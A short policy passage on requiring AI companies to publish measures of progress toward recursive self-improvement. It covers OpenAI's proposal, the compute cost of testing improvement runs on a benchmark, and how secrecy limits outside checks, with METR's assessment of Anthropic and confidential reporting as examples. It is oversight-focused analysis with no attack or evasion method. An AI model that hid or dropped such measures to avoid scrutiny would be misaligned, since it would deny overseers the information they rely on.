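OpenAI wants governments to require it and other companies to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement, and says it will keep publishing figures even if they don't. A requirement would stop companies from dropping a measure when the result looked bad. But figures alone don't determine how anyone should respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has published several such measures without proposing a level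 at which they would trigger limits.

Cost is a real objection for academic researchers, but a weaker one for large companies. Testing the results of 74 improvement runs once on every RSI Bench task would take up to about 40,000 H100-hours, which a company with 1,000 spare H100s could complete in less than two days. The improvement runs and the model's tokens would add to the cost. Still, a company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford a few well-designed comparisons.

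Secrecy is harder to deal with. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to reveal whether the company had redacted anything important, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are but can't check the conclusions. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. This would protect individual companies, but rapid acceleration at one of them might not show up in the totals. For a swap of improvers, a company could publish the gains on each side, the number of runs and the cost without revealing what the new improver does, and an outside auditor could check the records. Competitors would still learn that the approach works, so companies may be least willing to publish these figures for the most important results.
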